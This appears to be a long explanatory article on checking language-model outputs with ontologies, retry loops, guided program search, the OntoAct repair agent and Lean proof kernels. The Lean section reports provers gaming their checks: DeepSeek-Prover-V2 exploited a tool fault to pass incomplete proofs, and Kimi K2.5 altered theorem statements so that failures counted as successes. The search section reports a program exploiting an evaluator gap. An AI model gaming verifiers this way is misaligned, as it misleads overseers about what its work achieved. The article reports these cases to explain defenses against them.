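The weakest models gained most, and Sonnet barely changed. Across all seven models, accuracy was 2.1 points higher with the ontology from the data than with the published one. A likely reason is that the ontology from the data describes the data as it is, including terms the published one omits.

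Many ontologies are too long to fit in a prompt, and models don't reliably recall identifiers, so some systems look terms up in the ontology. SPIRES, a 2023 method in the OntoGPT software, prompts a model to fill in a schema from a text, then uses separate software to match the extracted names to ontology identifiers.

Reder, Collins and colleagues left more of the matching to the model in *LLM-retrieval based scientific knowledge grounding* (2025). GPT-4o summarized the hypothesis of each of 15 papers on yeast and extracted 123 genes, chemicals and other entities. For each entity, it wrote a search phrase (such as "protein synthesis rate" for "protein production rate"), received the five closest terms from an ontology, and picked one.

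Every candidate in such a list is a real term, but the model can still pick the wrong one. If the search misses the right term, the model has only wrong ones to choose from. Reder and colleagues had three scientists score each choice as unrelated, related or a very good fit. They report that the system came close to human performance, but they tested it on only nine chemicals.

### Compiling the ontology into a schema or a mask

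An engineer can also translate the ontology into a schema, in which classes become record types, relations become fields, and lists of terms become allowed values. *Generative Ontology* (Cheung, 2026) does this for board games. Its schema requires every game to have a goal, an end condition and two to four mechanisms from a fixed list, such as deck building. Separate code checks rules that connect fields, for example that a deck-building game includes cards.

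Cheung had Claude Sonnet 4 design 30 games under each of four conditions. Without a schema, the designs averaged 5.03 consistency errors. The schema reduced this to 0.10, and adding the ontology's rules reduced it to zero. But with those rules and a single agent, completeness fell from 100% to 83% because some details were missing. Another run of the same model scored the designs for creative quality. Constraints alone didn't raise those scores, which rose only when several agents with different roles worked on each design.

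Cheung then applied the checker to 20 published games, including Catan and Wingspan. They averaged 2.80 errors, compared with 1.27 for the generated designs. Cheung attributes the higher average to components of published games, such as custom boards, that don't fit the checker's categories and were therefore counted as errors. The same 30 generated designs had no errors in the first experiment, so the two experiments evidently counted errors differently.

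A decoder can also use the ontology while the model writes. After the model writes "P1 supplies", the decoder looks up the type of P1, finds that a Pump can supply only Tanks, and masks every name except T1. A stricter version allows only connections already recorded in a graph of facts. This suits a system that answers questions from a database, but it is useless for extracting new facts from maintenance notes because the model can't write a connection that the graph lacks.

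In 2024, Mehenni and Zouaq used an ontology to constrain summaries of clinical notes, aiming to reduce hallucinations. Cheung calls their work the closest precedent for Generative Ontology.

### How ontologies perform as checkers

In the same UniProt experiment, Orzechowski and colleagues tested whether an ontology could be used to detect wrong answers after a model had written them. They treated domain and range rules as constraints, as SHACL does, and also required queries to use only terms declared in the ontology. The seven models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of the 4,410 answers contained a query that the software could check. They also planted faults in correct queries, and 9,753 of these faults changed the answer.

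The study tested UniProt's own ontology, the one from the data, and ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary with the names masked. The simplest baseline flagged any query that returned no results.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Planted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| UniProt's ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
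| Ontology from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Ontologies by Claude, masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55–56% | 1.2–1.3% |

The planted faults make every check look better than it is. Most of these faults produced empty results, while almost all of the models' real mistakes returned plausible ones. UniProt's ontology flagged the models' right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Its flags were right only 1.6 percentage points more often than random flags, a difference that could be chance.

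Two annotators examined a sample of the false alarms. Most came from terms that the ontology doesn't declare, and most of the rest from the closed-world reading, which penalizes an item for having no recorded type. The same rules reject `ex:feeds` and P9 in the factory, where they work because the ontology and the inventory are complete. The ontology of Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, leaves out four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in its data. UniProt's ontology declares that one property has floating-point values, but all 139 of its values are integers.

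An ontology built from the data avoids these mismatches because it allows any pattern that occurs at least five times, but this means it also allows mistakes that occur that often. Having a model write the ontology isn't reliably better. One of the three ontologies Claude wrote from the unmasked summary caught 43.4% of the wrong answers but also flagged 24.3% of the right ones.

In UniProt's ontology and the masked ones, disjointness statements flagged no answer that another rule hadn't already flagged. An OWL reasoner can reject "T1 supplies P1" only if the ontology states that a Tank can't be a Pump. A closed-world check rejects it without that statement, because the data doesn't list T1 as a Pump.

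None of the three kinds of ontology in the table caught any of the 245 planted faults that changed a query's meaning but kept its form, for instance by asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. Real mistakes were often similar. In a sample of 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, the annotators agreed on the cause of 41. In 21 of these the query followed the wrong path through the data, and in 13 it used the wrong filter or scope. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a query whose types are all correct but which answers "Who founded Dublin?" with the people born there.

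An ontology check doesn't use the question, so it can't detect that a query asks something different. A language model judge that was given both the question and the query caught all 41 planted meaning changes it examined. It also flagged right answers about as often as the check against UniProt's ontology did.

### Facts that the ontology can't express

Some false records arise because the ontology can't express the true fact. Suppose the maintenance notes say that P2 supplied T1 until March. The relation "supplies" links a pump to a tank but can't include a date, so the model has to either omit the fact or write "P2 supplies T1". The second option passes every type check, even though P2 no longer supplies T1.

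The engineer could add a class called Connection, with fields for the pump, the tank, and the start and end dates. Alternatively, the SHACL 1.2 draft lets a shape require extra information about a triple, such as a date or a source.

Other rules compare numbers. For example, a pump should supply a tank only if its flow rate exceeds the tank's demand. OWL can't compare numbers that belong to two different things, but an extension of SHACL can, by running a database query as a constraint. The query checks only the recorded flow rate, so it can miss a worn pump that no longer reaches that rate.

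A false statement can still pass validation if it is well typed. If a shape requires every record to cite a line in the maintenance notes, the validator can reject "P2 supplies T1" when the citation is missing. But if the model cites a line about P1, the record passes, because the validator doesn't check the citation against the text of the notes.

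## How does a propose-and-check loop work, and when does it pay?

When a checker rejects a candidate, most systems ask the model to try again. Extra attempts make it more likely that some candidate passes, but they don't make a passing candidate more likely to be right. The chance that a passing candidate is right depends on how often the model produces right candidates and how often the checker accepts wrong ones.

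### One pass through the loop

The basic loop has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a candidate.
2. The checker accepts it, rejects it, or reports that it can't decide.
3. If the checker accepts, the system returns the candidate and stops.
4. If not, the system asks the model again, with or without the reason for the rejection.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, the system gives up.

Suppose the factory's checker tests each statement against the type rule and the inventory. The model proposes "T1 supplies P1", and the checker returns an error saying that a supplier must be a Pump. The model then proposes "P9 supplies T1", and the checker returns an error saying that the inventory has no P9. The model's third proposal, "P2 supplies T1", is false, but it passes and the loop stops because the checker doesn't test for that kind of error.

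Designers have to decide what the system does when it runs out of retries. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that checks a model's inputs and outputs against "contracts", conditions that a programmer writes in advance. The software adds the error messages from all earlier attempts to the next prompt and limits the number of retries. If the output still fails, the software can return a safe default or the unchecked output. Returning the unchecked output keeps the system running, but a program that receives it can no longer assume that it meets the contract.

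### Resampling and repair

In *resampling*, the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The attempts are independent and can run in parallel, but a rejection doesn't inform the next one. *Repair* adds the checker's reasons for rejecting an answer to the prompt. This helps when the model would otherwise repeat the same mistake, although the model may remove the reported error without fixing the underlying problem.

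A system can also generate a fixed number of candidates and use the checker to choose one. In *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026), vision-language models described physical scenes as a starting state, a change and a resulting state. A mostly rule-based checker tested whether each description was physically consistent. Choosing among eight descriptions instead of generating only one raised the share of chosen descriptions that were valid by four to seven percentage points, and larger batches added little.

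*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) generalizes the repair loop. A model proposes a plan, a set of "critics" tests it, and the problems they find go back to the model. Engineers can add or remove critics individually, which is harder to do with the rules inside a planning program. If the critics are sound, every accepted plan is valid, but the system is complete only if the model can generate every plan that might be needed.

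That second condition can be hard to meet. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the method to travel planning, with at most ten rounds per task. With one set of critics, GPT-3.5-Turbo delivered a plan every time, but only 2.8% of the plans met all the requirements.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Let $p$ be the fraction of candidates that are correct. Suppose the checker passes every correct candidate and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is then

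$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

When $f$ is 5%, this share is 83% for a model that is right 20% of the time and 17% for one that is right 1% of the time. In the second case, if the model produces 1,000 candidates, all 10 correct ones pass, along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones.

| | f = 50% | f = 5% | f = 0.5% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 20% | 33% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| p = 1% | 2% | 17% | 67% | 100% |

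Harder tasks need stricter checkers. If $f$ is zero, as it is for a correct proof checker, everything the checker accepts meets the specification, no matter how weak the proposer is.

A weak proposer still needs many attempts. With $p$ at 1% and $f$ at zero, 100 independent attempts produce at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95% of the time. If $p$ is also zero, the loop returns nothing, however many attempts it makes.

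Real checkers also reject some correct candidates. If the checker passes only a fraction $t$ of them, the share becomes

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

A low $t$ wastes attempts, and if $t$ is zero, no correct answer ever gets through.

### Why more attempts can lower accuracy

The formula doesn't contain the number of attempts, so making more attempts at a single task doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct, though it does change that share across a mixture of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $p$ at 20%, half are hard, with $p$ at 1%, and $f$ is 5% for both. The system stops at the first candidate that passes.

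| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85.0% |
| 7 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 39.9% |
| No limit | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is seven attempts. After that, more than half of the newly accepted answers come from the hard tasks, where five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

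Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They let models retry problems from HumanEval and MBPP until a program passed the original tests, then graded it with a much larger set of tests. Even ignoring the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

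Programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. The formula predicts this, because weaker models have a lower $p$. Stroebl and colleagues also observed that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that pass incomplete tests, which would raise $f$ as well. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so $f$ evidently varies by task.

This limits the accuracy that retries can achieve. In the example with $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, no number of retries raises accuracy above 83%, so a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate.

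False acceptances can occasionally help by accident. When many problems share one budget of attempts, a system that works on each problem until an answer passes can get stuck on the hard ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) notes that wrongly accepted answers let such a system move on sooner, leaving more attempts for problems it can solve.

### When the loop is worth its cost

If each attempt has probability $p$ of being correct and the checker is perfect, the loop needs $1/p$ attempts on average. If an attempt costs 1 cent and a check costs 0.1 cents, a correct answer costs 5.5 cents at $p$ = 20% and 110 cents at $p$ = 1%. The loop is worth using if that cost is less than the price of a stronger model or a person's time.

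A checker can also use fewer resources than *voting*, in which a model answers several times and the system takes the most common answer. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) compares the two on small models that run on a personal computer. In the paper's method, the model only translates the puzzle's text into constraints, such as "x comes before y". Software checks that the constraints are well formed and grounded in the text, repairs some local errors without calling the model again, and passes the result to a solver.

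On 120 generated puzzles about ordering, Qwen3-4B reached 98.3% accuracy this way with one call per puzzle, compared with 70.0% for a vote among five answers. On 120 puzzles adapted from a public benchmark, the scores were 93.3% and 28.3%.

The advantage depended on the task and the model. On puzzles that also gave each item a type, Qwen did well enough by answering directly that translating them for a solver wasn't worthwhile. Another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, often failed to translate these puzzles at all. Ramírez and Alvarez warn that if the translation leaves out part of the meaning, the solver can make an answer "look more rigorous without making it more correct".

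### Search guided by a score

Some checkers return a number, such as a program's running time or the length of a delivery route, instead of a verdict. A system can then keep the best candidates and ask the model to improve them. Unlike resampling, this can produce answers that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

According to *Module*, a University of Virginia course page on coding agents, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was the first major demonstration of this approach. A model wrote variants of a Python function, an evaluator scored them, and the next prompt drew on a database of earlier solutions. FunSearch found new results in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

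AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, extended the method from a single function to arbitrary blocks of code, as *ImprovEvolve* (2026) explains. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

1. The system draws programs and prompts from its stores.
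2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs, then scores and ranks them.
4. Only the top-ranked correct programs enter the database.

The system also preserves some variety, for example by keeping programs of different lengths, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system designed a circuit that went into the company's next AI chips. It also reduced excess writes to storage in a large database by 20%. Google made the system available to all its cloud customers in July (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

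*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a more measured account of using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal state. The researchers recommend AlphaEvolve for problems that reduce to one or a few numbers. Building a good evaluator took them a lot of work, and the resulting probes improved less on test data than they expected.

Later systems vary in size. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used a single Python script, with no database of past programs and one model call per round. It broke ten circle-packing records for $28, and an independent program verified the results.

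Quantum computing suits this method because a circuit's size and correctness can both be defined exactly. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for seven of eight tasks, the method found circuits that needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation, than the best previous designs. But ordinary computers can test quantum programs only on small or restricted cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that avoid this limit by proving each program's correctness and resource use in Lean. Their programs improved on earlier ones by up to 1.4 times for parallel search and 290 times for arithmetic.

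A guided search is also good at finding gaps in its evaluator. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods 40 times each, with 200 rounds per run. In one task, a program had to schedule 100 transactions so that they finished quickly. The evaluator rejected schedules that listed a transaction twice but didn't check that all 100 were present. The top program scheduled only one transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result.

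Two of the 40 runs with that method found this trick. A team that had made only one of those runs would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, compared with 44% for a team that had made ten. More searching raises the risk of a false result because the search keeps whatever scores highest. Training a model on a checker's verdicts creates a similar risk.

More runs can also change which method looks best. On a data-transfer planning task, the method that ranked last after one run ranked first after 40. Oved and colleagues found no fixed rule for dividing a budget of proposals between fresh starts and further rounds. With 800 proposals on another task, one method did best with four starts of 196 rounds each, and another method did best with 36 starts of 22 rounds each.

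### OntoAct: checking explanations before repairs

A factory fault is harder to check than a program, because the evidence is incomplete and a wrong repair wastes time. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses a typed ontology to find and repair such faults, and tested it on simulated factories in the video game Factorio. Each factory has one hidden fault and a set of old maintenance records. The agent can inspect units, wait, replace a unit or refill a storage, and a successful repair ends the task.

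Before the repairs begin, the model reads the records and proposes *axioms*, which are facts about particular units or general patterns. In one of the paper's examples, a machine stopped because the storage that feeds it was empty and nothing was arriving. Workers refilled the storage, and the machine restarted. The model can extract a pattern from the log of this incident: if a machine stops, the storage that feeds it may have run out, and the repair is to refill it. The pattern refers to types, so it applies to other machines.

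An axiom has to pass several tests before the agent can use it:

- It must use only the types and relations in a fixed schema.
- It must cite at least one record.
- For a repair pattern, at least one cited incident must show the same link between symptom and cause, where the records describe a repair. If none does, the model gets one chance to revise the pattern.
- A pattern can't name the stopped machine as its own cause if a recorded incident with the same symptom ended with the repair of another unit.

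During a repair, the model proposes *hypotheses* about the current fault, each with conditions that the agent can observe. A condition is true, false or unknown. The hypothesis is *refuted* if any condition is false, *confirmed* if all are true, and *open* otherwise. For a storage that may have run out, the possibilities include:

| Stock | Incoming material | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Confirmed |
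| 0 | Not yet inspected | Open |
| 0 | Arriving | Refuted |
| 5 | Not yet inspected | Refuted |

"Confirmed" means only that the observations fit. If the agent carries out the repair and the fault remains, the checker refutes the hypothesis.

The checker blocks an action that violates a learned condition. It also blocks a repair unless a confirmed hypothesis calls for that repair on that unit and its conditions still hold, but the agent can inspect units without one. A blocked action goes back to the model with the reasons, but only once. If the second proposal also fails, the agent carries it out anyway, so the checker doesn't guarantee that every repair has support.

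### How well OntoAct repaired the factories

The table shows the share of faults each method repaired and the average number of needless repairs per task. All the methods used GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning.

| Method | Small (28 tasks) | Medium (36 tasks) | Large (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | 78.6%, 1.9 | 83.3%, 2.4 | 90.0%, 1.6 |
| IfR, rules in ordinary language | 64.3%, 6.4 | 66.7%, 11.9 | 65.0%, 17.8 |
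| ReAct, no records | 39.3%, 4.6 | 52.8%, 11.3 | 45.0%, 16.1 |
| ReAct with retrieved records | 39.3%, 7.2 | 52.8%, 13.4 | 40.0%, 19.6 |
| Reflexion, notes on the records | 42.9%, 5.3 | 33.3%, 15.4 | 22.5%, 23.2 |
| WALL-E, learned rules as code | 10.7%, 7.1 | 36.1%, 10.1 | 37.5%, 14.9 |
| NeSyC, learned logic and a planner | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 |

OntoAct's lead came mainly from faults that required the agent to follow a chain of dependencies across several records. In the large factories, it repaired 14 of 17 such faults, and IfR repaired 4. When the agent had to rule out known explanations, IfR did as well or slightly better. Lee and colleagues designed the test and adapted the rival methods to it, which may have favored their system.

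The experiments didn't include a version of OntoAct without its checker, so the results don't show how much of its lead came from checking. Some of the lead came from better proposals. In the large factories, the first unit that OntoAct proposed to replace was the faulty one in 57.5% of tasks, compared with 5% for WALL-E and none for IfR. These figures include proposals that the checker then blocked.

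The record of hypotheses gives more direct evidence about the filter. In the medium factories, 28 of 272 hypotheses named the true fault. By the end, the system had discarded 243 of the 244 wrong ones and 8 of the 28 right ones, so 20 of the 21 that remained were right. In the formula, $p$ was 10%, $f$ was 0.4% and $t$ was 71%. Some of this filtering came from failed repairs rather than advance checks.

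A second test used Mars, a survival game with altered rules. It shows why a check is useful even when the agent has the right knowledge. Lee and colleagues looked at resource requirements that both OntoAct and IfR had learned correctly. In 70 of 245 cases, OntoAct's first proposal violated these requirements, and the checker caught every violation before the agent acted. IfR had no such check, so it attempted all 20 of its invalid actions, and each one failed.

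The loop worked better when the model reasoned longer or was larger. In the medium factories, OntoAct's success rate rose from 83.3% to 97.2% when the same model reasoned at length first, and to 100% with the larger GPT-5.6 Terra. Needless repairs fell from 2.4 per task to 0.8 with longer reasoning and 0.4 with Terra. IfR's success rate with Terra was still 66.7%, and it made 7.9 needless repairs per task.

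A checker also has to test the right property, as one task in WALL-E shows. The model predicted that replacing a certain unit would fail. WALL-E's rules tested whether the agent could carry out the replacement, not whether it would help. They found no obstacle, so the model changed its prediction and the agent went ahead, but the unit wasn't the cause of the fault.

### When the checker is too strict

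NeSyC avoided needless repairs only because it made no repairs. It did nothing but wait across 3,000 turns in the small and medium factories. In 47 of 64 tasks, its planner's first output contained no plan, and in the other 17 it contained only a single instruction to wait.

Lee and colleagues don't establish why the planner failed in the factories, but they trace the cause in Mars, where NeSyC waited on 5,325 of 6,326 turns. Some of its learned rules were wrong or too restrictive. One required the agent to hold a tool without limiting this to actions that need one, so it contradicted the starting state. The system could correct its rules only after the game rejected a command, and because it mostly waited, it rarely got the evidence it needed to relax them.

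In ALFWorld, a test with household tasks, NeSyC's planner completed none of 134 tasks because it couldn't plan around objects that the agent hadn't yet seen. When the researchers gave it the location of every object, it completed 35. All these results come from their own reconstruction of NeSyC and may not reflect the original system.

To detect an over-strict checker, developers need to count errors and also measure how many correct candidates the checker accepts, or how many tasks the system finishes. By error count alone, NeSyC would look like the safest method in the table.

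### When the checker covers too little

A checker can also be right every time it rejects something and still miss most errors. In a small simulation, a developer tested a rule-based check on citations drawn at random from a mix of real and fabricated ones. Each citation started with a score of 100 and lost points for signs such as an old date, a suspicious website or the language of conspiracy theories. The check rejected any that scored below a threshold.

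The sample contained about 48 real citations and 52 fabricated ones. The check rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and none of the real ones. Many of the 33 fabricated citations that passed were invented health claims with none of the listed signs. With $f$ at 63%, the share of real citations rose only from 48% to 59%. The developer had written the fabricated citations for the test, and they were fairly obvious, so the check might catch a smaller share in practice.

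OntoAct had a similar gap in the game Mars. The agent issued 781 commands to craft or place something. It had learned a rule about the resources required for 159 of them, and none of those broke the game's requirements. It had no such rule for the other 622, and 363 of them broke the requirements.

### Why "unresolved" should be a separate verdict

The citation check accepted every citation that no rule flagged. A third verdict, "unresolved", would separate those citations from ones that had passed a positive test. For example, software could test whether the cited document exists and contains the quoted words. If the document isn't available, the citation would stay unresolved until a person or another program examines it.

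OntoAct's open hypotheses serve the same purpose. When a reading is missing, the system lists the inspections that could settle the question. If the checker treated the reading as false, the agent would discard good explanations before inspecting anything, and if it treated the reading as true, the agent would make repairs without evidence. Bourigault's checker also abstains when a problem doesn't provide enough information, for example about friction. It abstained on 7.2% of the descriptions.

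In a loop, a wrong rejection can also lead the model to replace a true answer with a false one. For example, a checker might reject "P9 supplies T1" because P9 is a new pump that nobody has registered. The model then tries again and may answer "P2 supplies T1", which passes. If the checker instead returned "unresolved", the system could stop and ask the engineer whether P9 exists.

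## What does it prove when an output passes the checker?

An output that passes a checker can still be wrong, either because a fault made the checker unsound or because the specification differs from what people wanted. Even with proof assistants, the strongest checkers available, people still have to trust several things.

### How a kernel makes the author irrelevant

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B", for instance, is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. This theorem turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A":

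```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The name `h` stands for the given pair, and the proof builds a new pair from its second and first parts. If a model wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the kernel would reject it because the first part is a proof of A where the type requires a proof of B. The kernel is a type checker, and its result doesn't depend on who or what produced the proof.

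People and models rarely write out every step of a proof. Instead, they call *tactics*, programs that simplify formulas or search for proofs. Tactics can be long and full of bugs, but the kernel checks the proofs they build, so a faulty tactic normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

The length of a proof doesn't matter to the reader either. Claude proved 30,300 theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Nobody has to read them to know what Claude proved. But a reader does have to trust five other things:

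| What a reader trusts | How it can fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | It accepts an invalid step | Run other kernels on the same proof |
| The axioms | The proof assumes something false or unproved | List every axiom that the proof uses |
| The definitions | A familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning | Read the definitions behind the statement |
| The statement | It differs from the intended theorem | Read it, or compare it with a trusted version |
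| The surrounding tools | They report success for a proof with a gap | Rebuild the proof separately |

Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and one governs how Lean treats different objects as equal. A proof can add other axioms. For example, Lean's placeholder `sorry`, which lets people postpone part of a proof, adds an axiom that proves any statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms and no placeholders.

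### What the invariant subspace proof establishes

Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem shows how much depends on the exact statement. A *Hilbert space* is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles make sense. An operator $T$ on the space $H$ moves its points in a linear way, without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. A subspace $M$ is *invariant* if $T$ never moves a point of $M$ out of it. The Lean theorem is that some operator $T$ has only the two trivial closed invariant subspaces:

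$$\exists\, T \;\; \forall M: \;\; (M \text{ is closed and } TM \subseteq M) \;\Rightarrow\; (M = \{0\} \text{ or } M = H)$$

"Closed" means that $M$ contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Go Check Yourself traced each term of the statement back to its definition in Mathlib. The theorem covers the standard space of infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Another version covers every infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space that is separable, meaning that some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space.

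If the Lean statement had required only a Banach space, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles between them, the theorem would not have been new. Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators of this kind on Banach spaces in the 1980s, and the kernel would still have accepted a proof of that forty-year-old result.

The other change drops the word "closed", which makes the statement false. For any nonzero point $x$, the finite linear combinations of $x$, $Tx$, $T^2x$ and so on form an invariant subspace. This subspace can't be the whole space, because a countable list of points can't generate an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space in this way. Go Check Yourself removed the word, confirmed that Claude's proof no longer passed, and proved in Lean that the altered statement is false.

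They tested one of the checkers similarly, by removing an axiom that the proof needs from the checker's list of permitted axioms. The checker correctly rejected the proof.

Claude's Lean files total 3,753 lines, but the proof depends on 55,855 definitions and theorems, most of them from Lean and Mathlib. The result also contradicts the conclusion of two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, that every operator on a separable Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. A reader who trusts the kernel and the definitions can conclude that each preprint contains an error without knowing where it is.

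### What Lean checked about matrix multiplication

The *exponent* of matrix multiplication describes how fast the required number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. The school method takes about $n^3$ operations for two $n \times n$ matrices, so the exponent is at most 3. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4.

That result has two halves. One is a method that reaches 9/4, which OpenAI published in October. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, rewrote that half for human readers. The other half is a proof that no method can do better. 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the bound as stated in the paper. For every $n$ of at least 2, an arithmetic circuit needs at least

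$$\left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{9/4} \right\rceil$$

multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by a constant. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is about 2.8 million, whereas the school method uses a billion. The theorem concerns an abstract model of computation, so it doesn't predict how fast a real chip multiplies matrices.

Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's 111-page paper comes with a partial machine-checked proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) shows how far the machine-checked part extends. The Lean code proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every *field*, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. The code passed two independent checkers after a rebuild from source.

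The code also covers a second problem, testing whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI proved a lower bound for a special kind of network but did not formalize the case of ordinary Boolean circuits. Go Check Yourself gives a Lean proof that translates such circuits into these networks. The paper's bound for circuits assumes OpenAI's bound for networks.

A reader therefore has to find out which of a paper's claims have a formal version. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's collection had grown to 730 manuscripts and that about 42% of its main results had formal proofs. Readers have only the written argument for the rest.

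### Faults in the tools around the kernel

In version 4.9.0 of Lean, a proof-search command could, under certain conditions, leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. The paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, reports that the smaller version of the model exploited this fault, producing proofs that compiled but did not prove their theorems.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much such proofs can inflate a score. They tested the model on 659 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The usual test checks that a proof compiles and scans it for the word `sorry`. They added an audit that lists the axioms behind each compiled proof. At 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 successes when the model wrote whole proofs and 11 when a search procedure guided it. At 128 attempts, it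 removed 8 and 19, respectively. For scale, the same search with a different model solved 26 of the problems in 32 attempts.

The fault was in the usual test, not the kernel. Lean had recorded that each proof depended on the placeholder axiom, but the test didn't check that record.

A model that can edit the whole file can also change the theorem. In early runs of an experiment in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), the open model Kimi K2.5 often edited text it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, and some failed attempts then counted as successes. The researchers had to add software that compared the file with the original and restored the protected parts.

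Newer systems rule this out from the start. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system developed mainly at Amazon. EasyProver freezes the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so the model can change only the proof. A separate tool, Comparator, then compiles the file, rejects any placeholder, and allows only axioms from a fixed list. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers also uses Comparator.

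### Faults in the kernel itself

These defenses assume that the kernel is correct. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for years people found very few serious kernel bugs. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and a short burst of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent might look for such a bug when it couldn't find a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

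One defense is to run several kernels. Programmers have written 36 Lean checkers, and a false proof would have to pass every one that a reader runs. But all of them implement the same logic, so they would share any flaw in the logic itself.

A *verified* checker addresses both problems, because it comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its own steps in set theory, but it was too slow. He then built con-leche, a verified checker, just in time for the Lean community to use it on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

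Even a verified checker requires some trust. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. A proof that a Lean checker never accepts a falsehood must therefore assume something beyond Lean's axioms.

### From a sentence to a formula

Everything so far concerns whether an output meets its specification. Suppose the factory's engineer wants to check the rule "Every pump has been inspected". In first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about things and their properties, the rule is

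$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Pump}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Inspected}(x))$$

which means that for every thing $x$, if $x$ is a pump, then $x$ has been inspected. A model might write "and" in place of "if … then":

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Pump}(x) \land \mathrm{Inspected}(x))$$

This means that everything in the factory is an inspected pump. Suppose somebody has inspected both pumps but not the tank.

| Item | Is it a pump? | Inspected? | If a pump, then inspected | A pump and inspected |
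|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| P2 | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| T1 | No | No | True | False |

A parser accepts both formulas because both follow the grammar of logic and use real terms with the right number of arguments, but only the right one is true of this factory.

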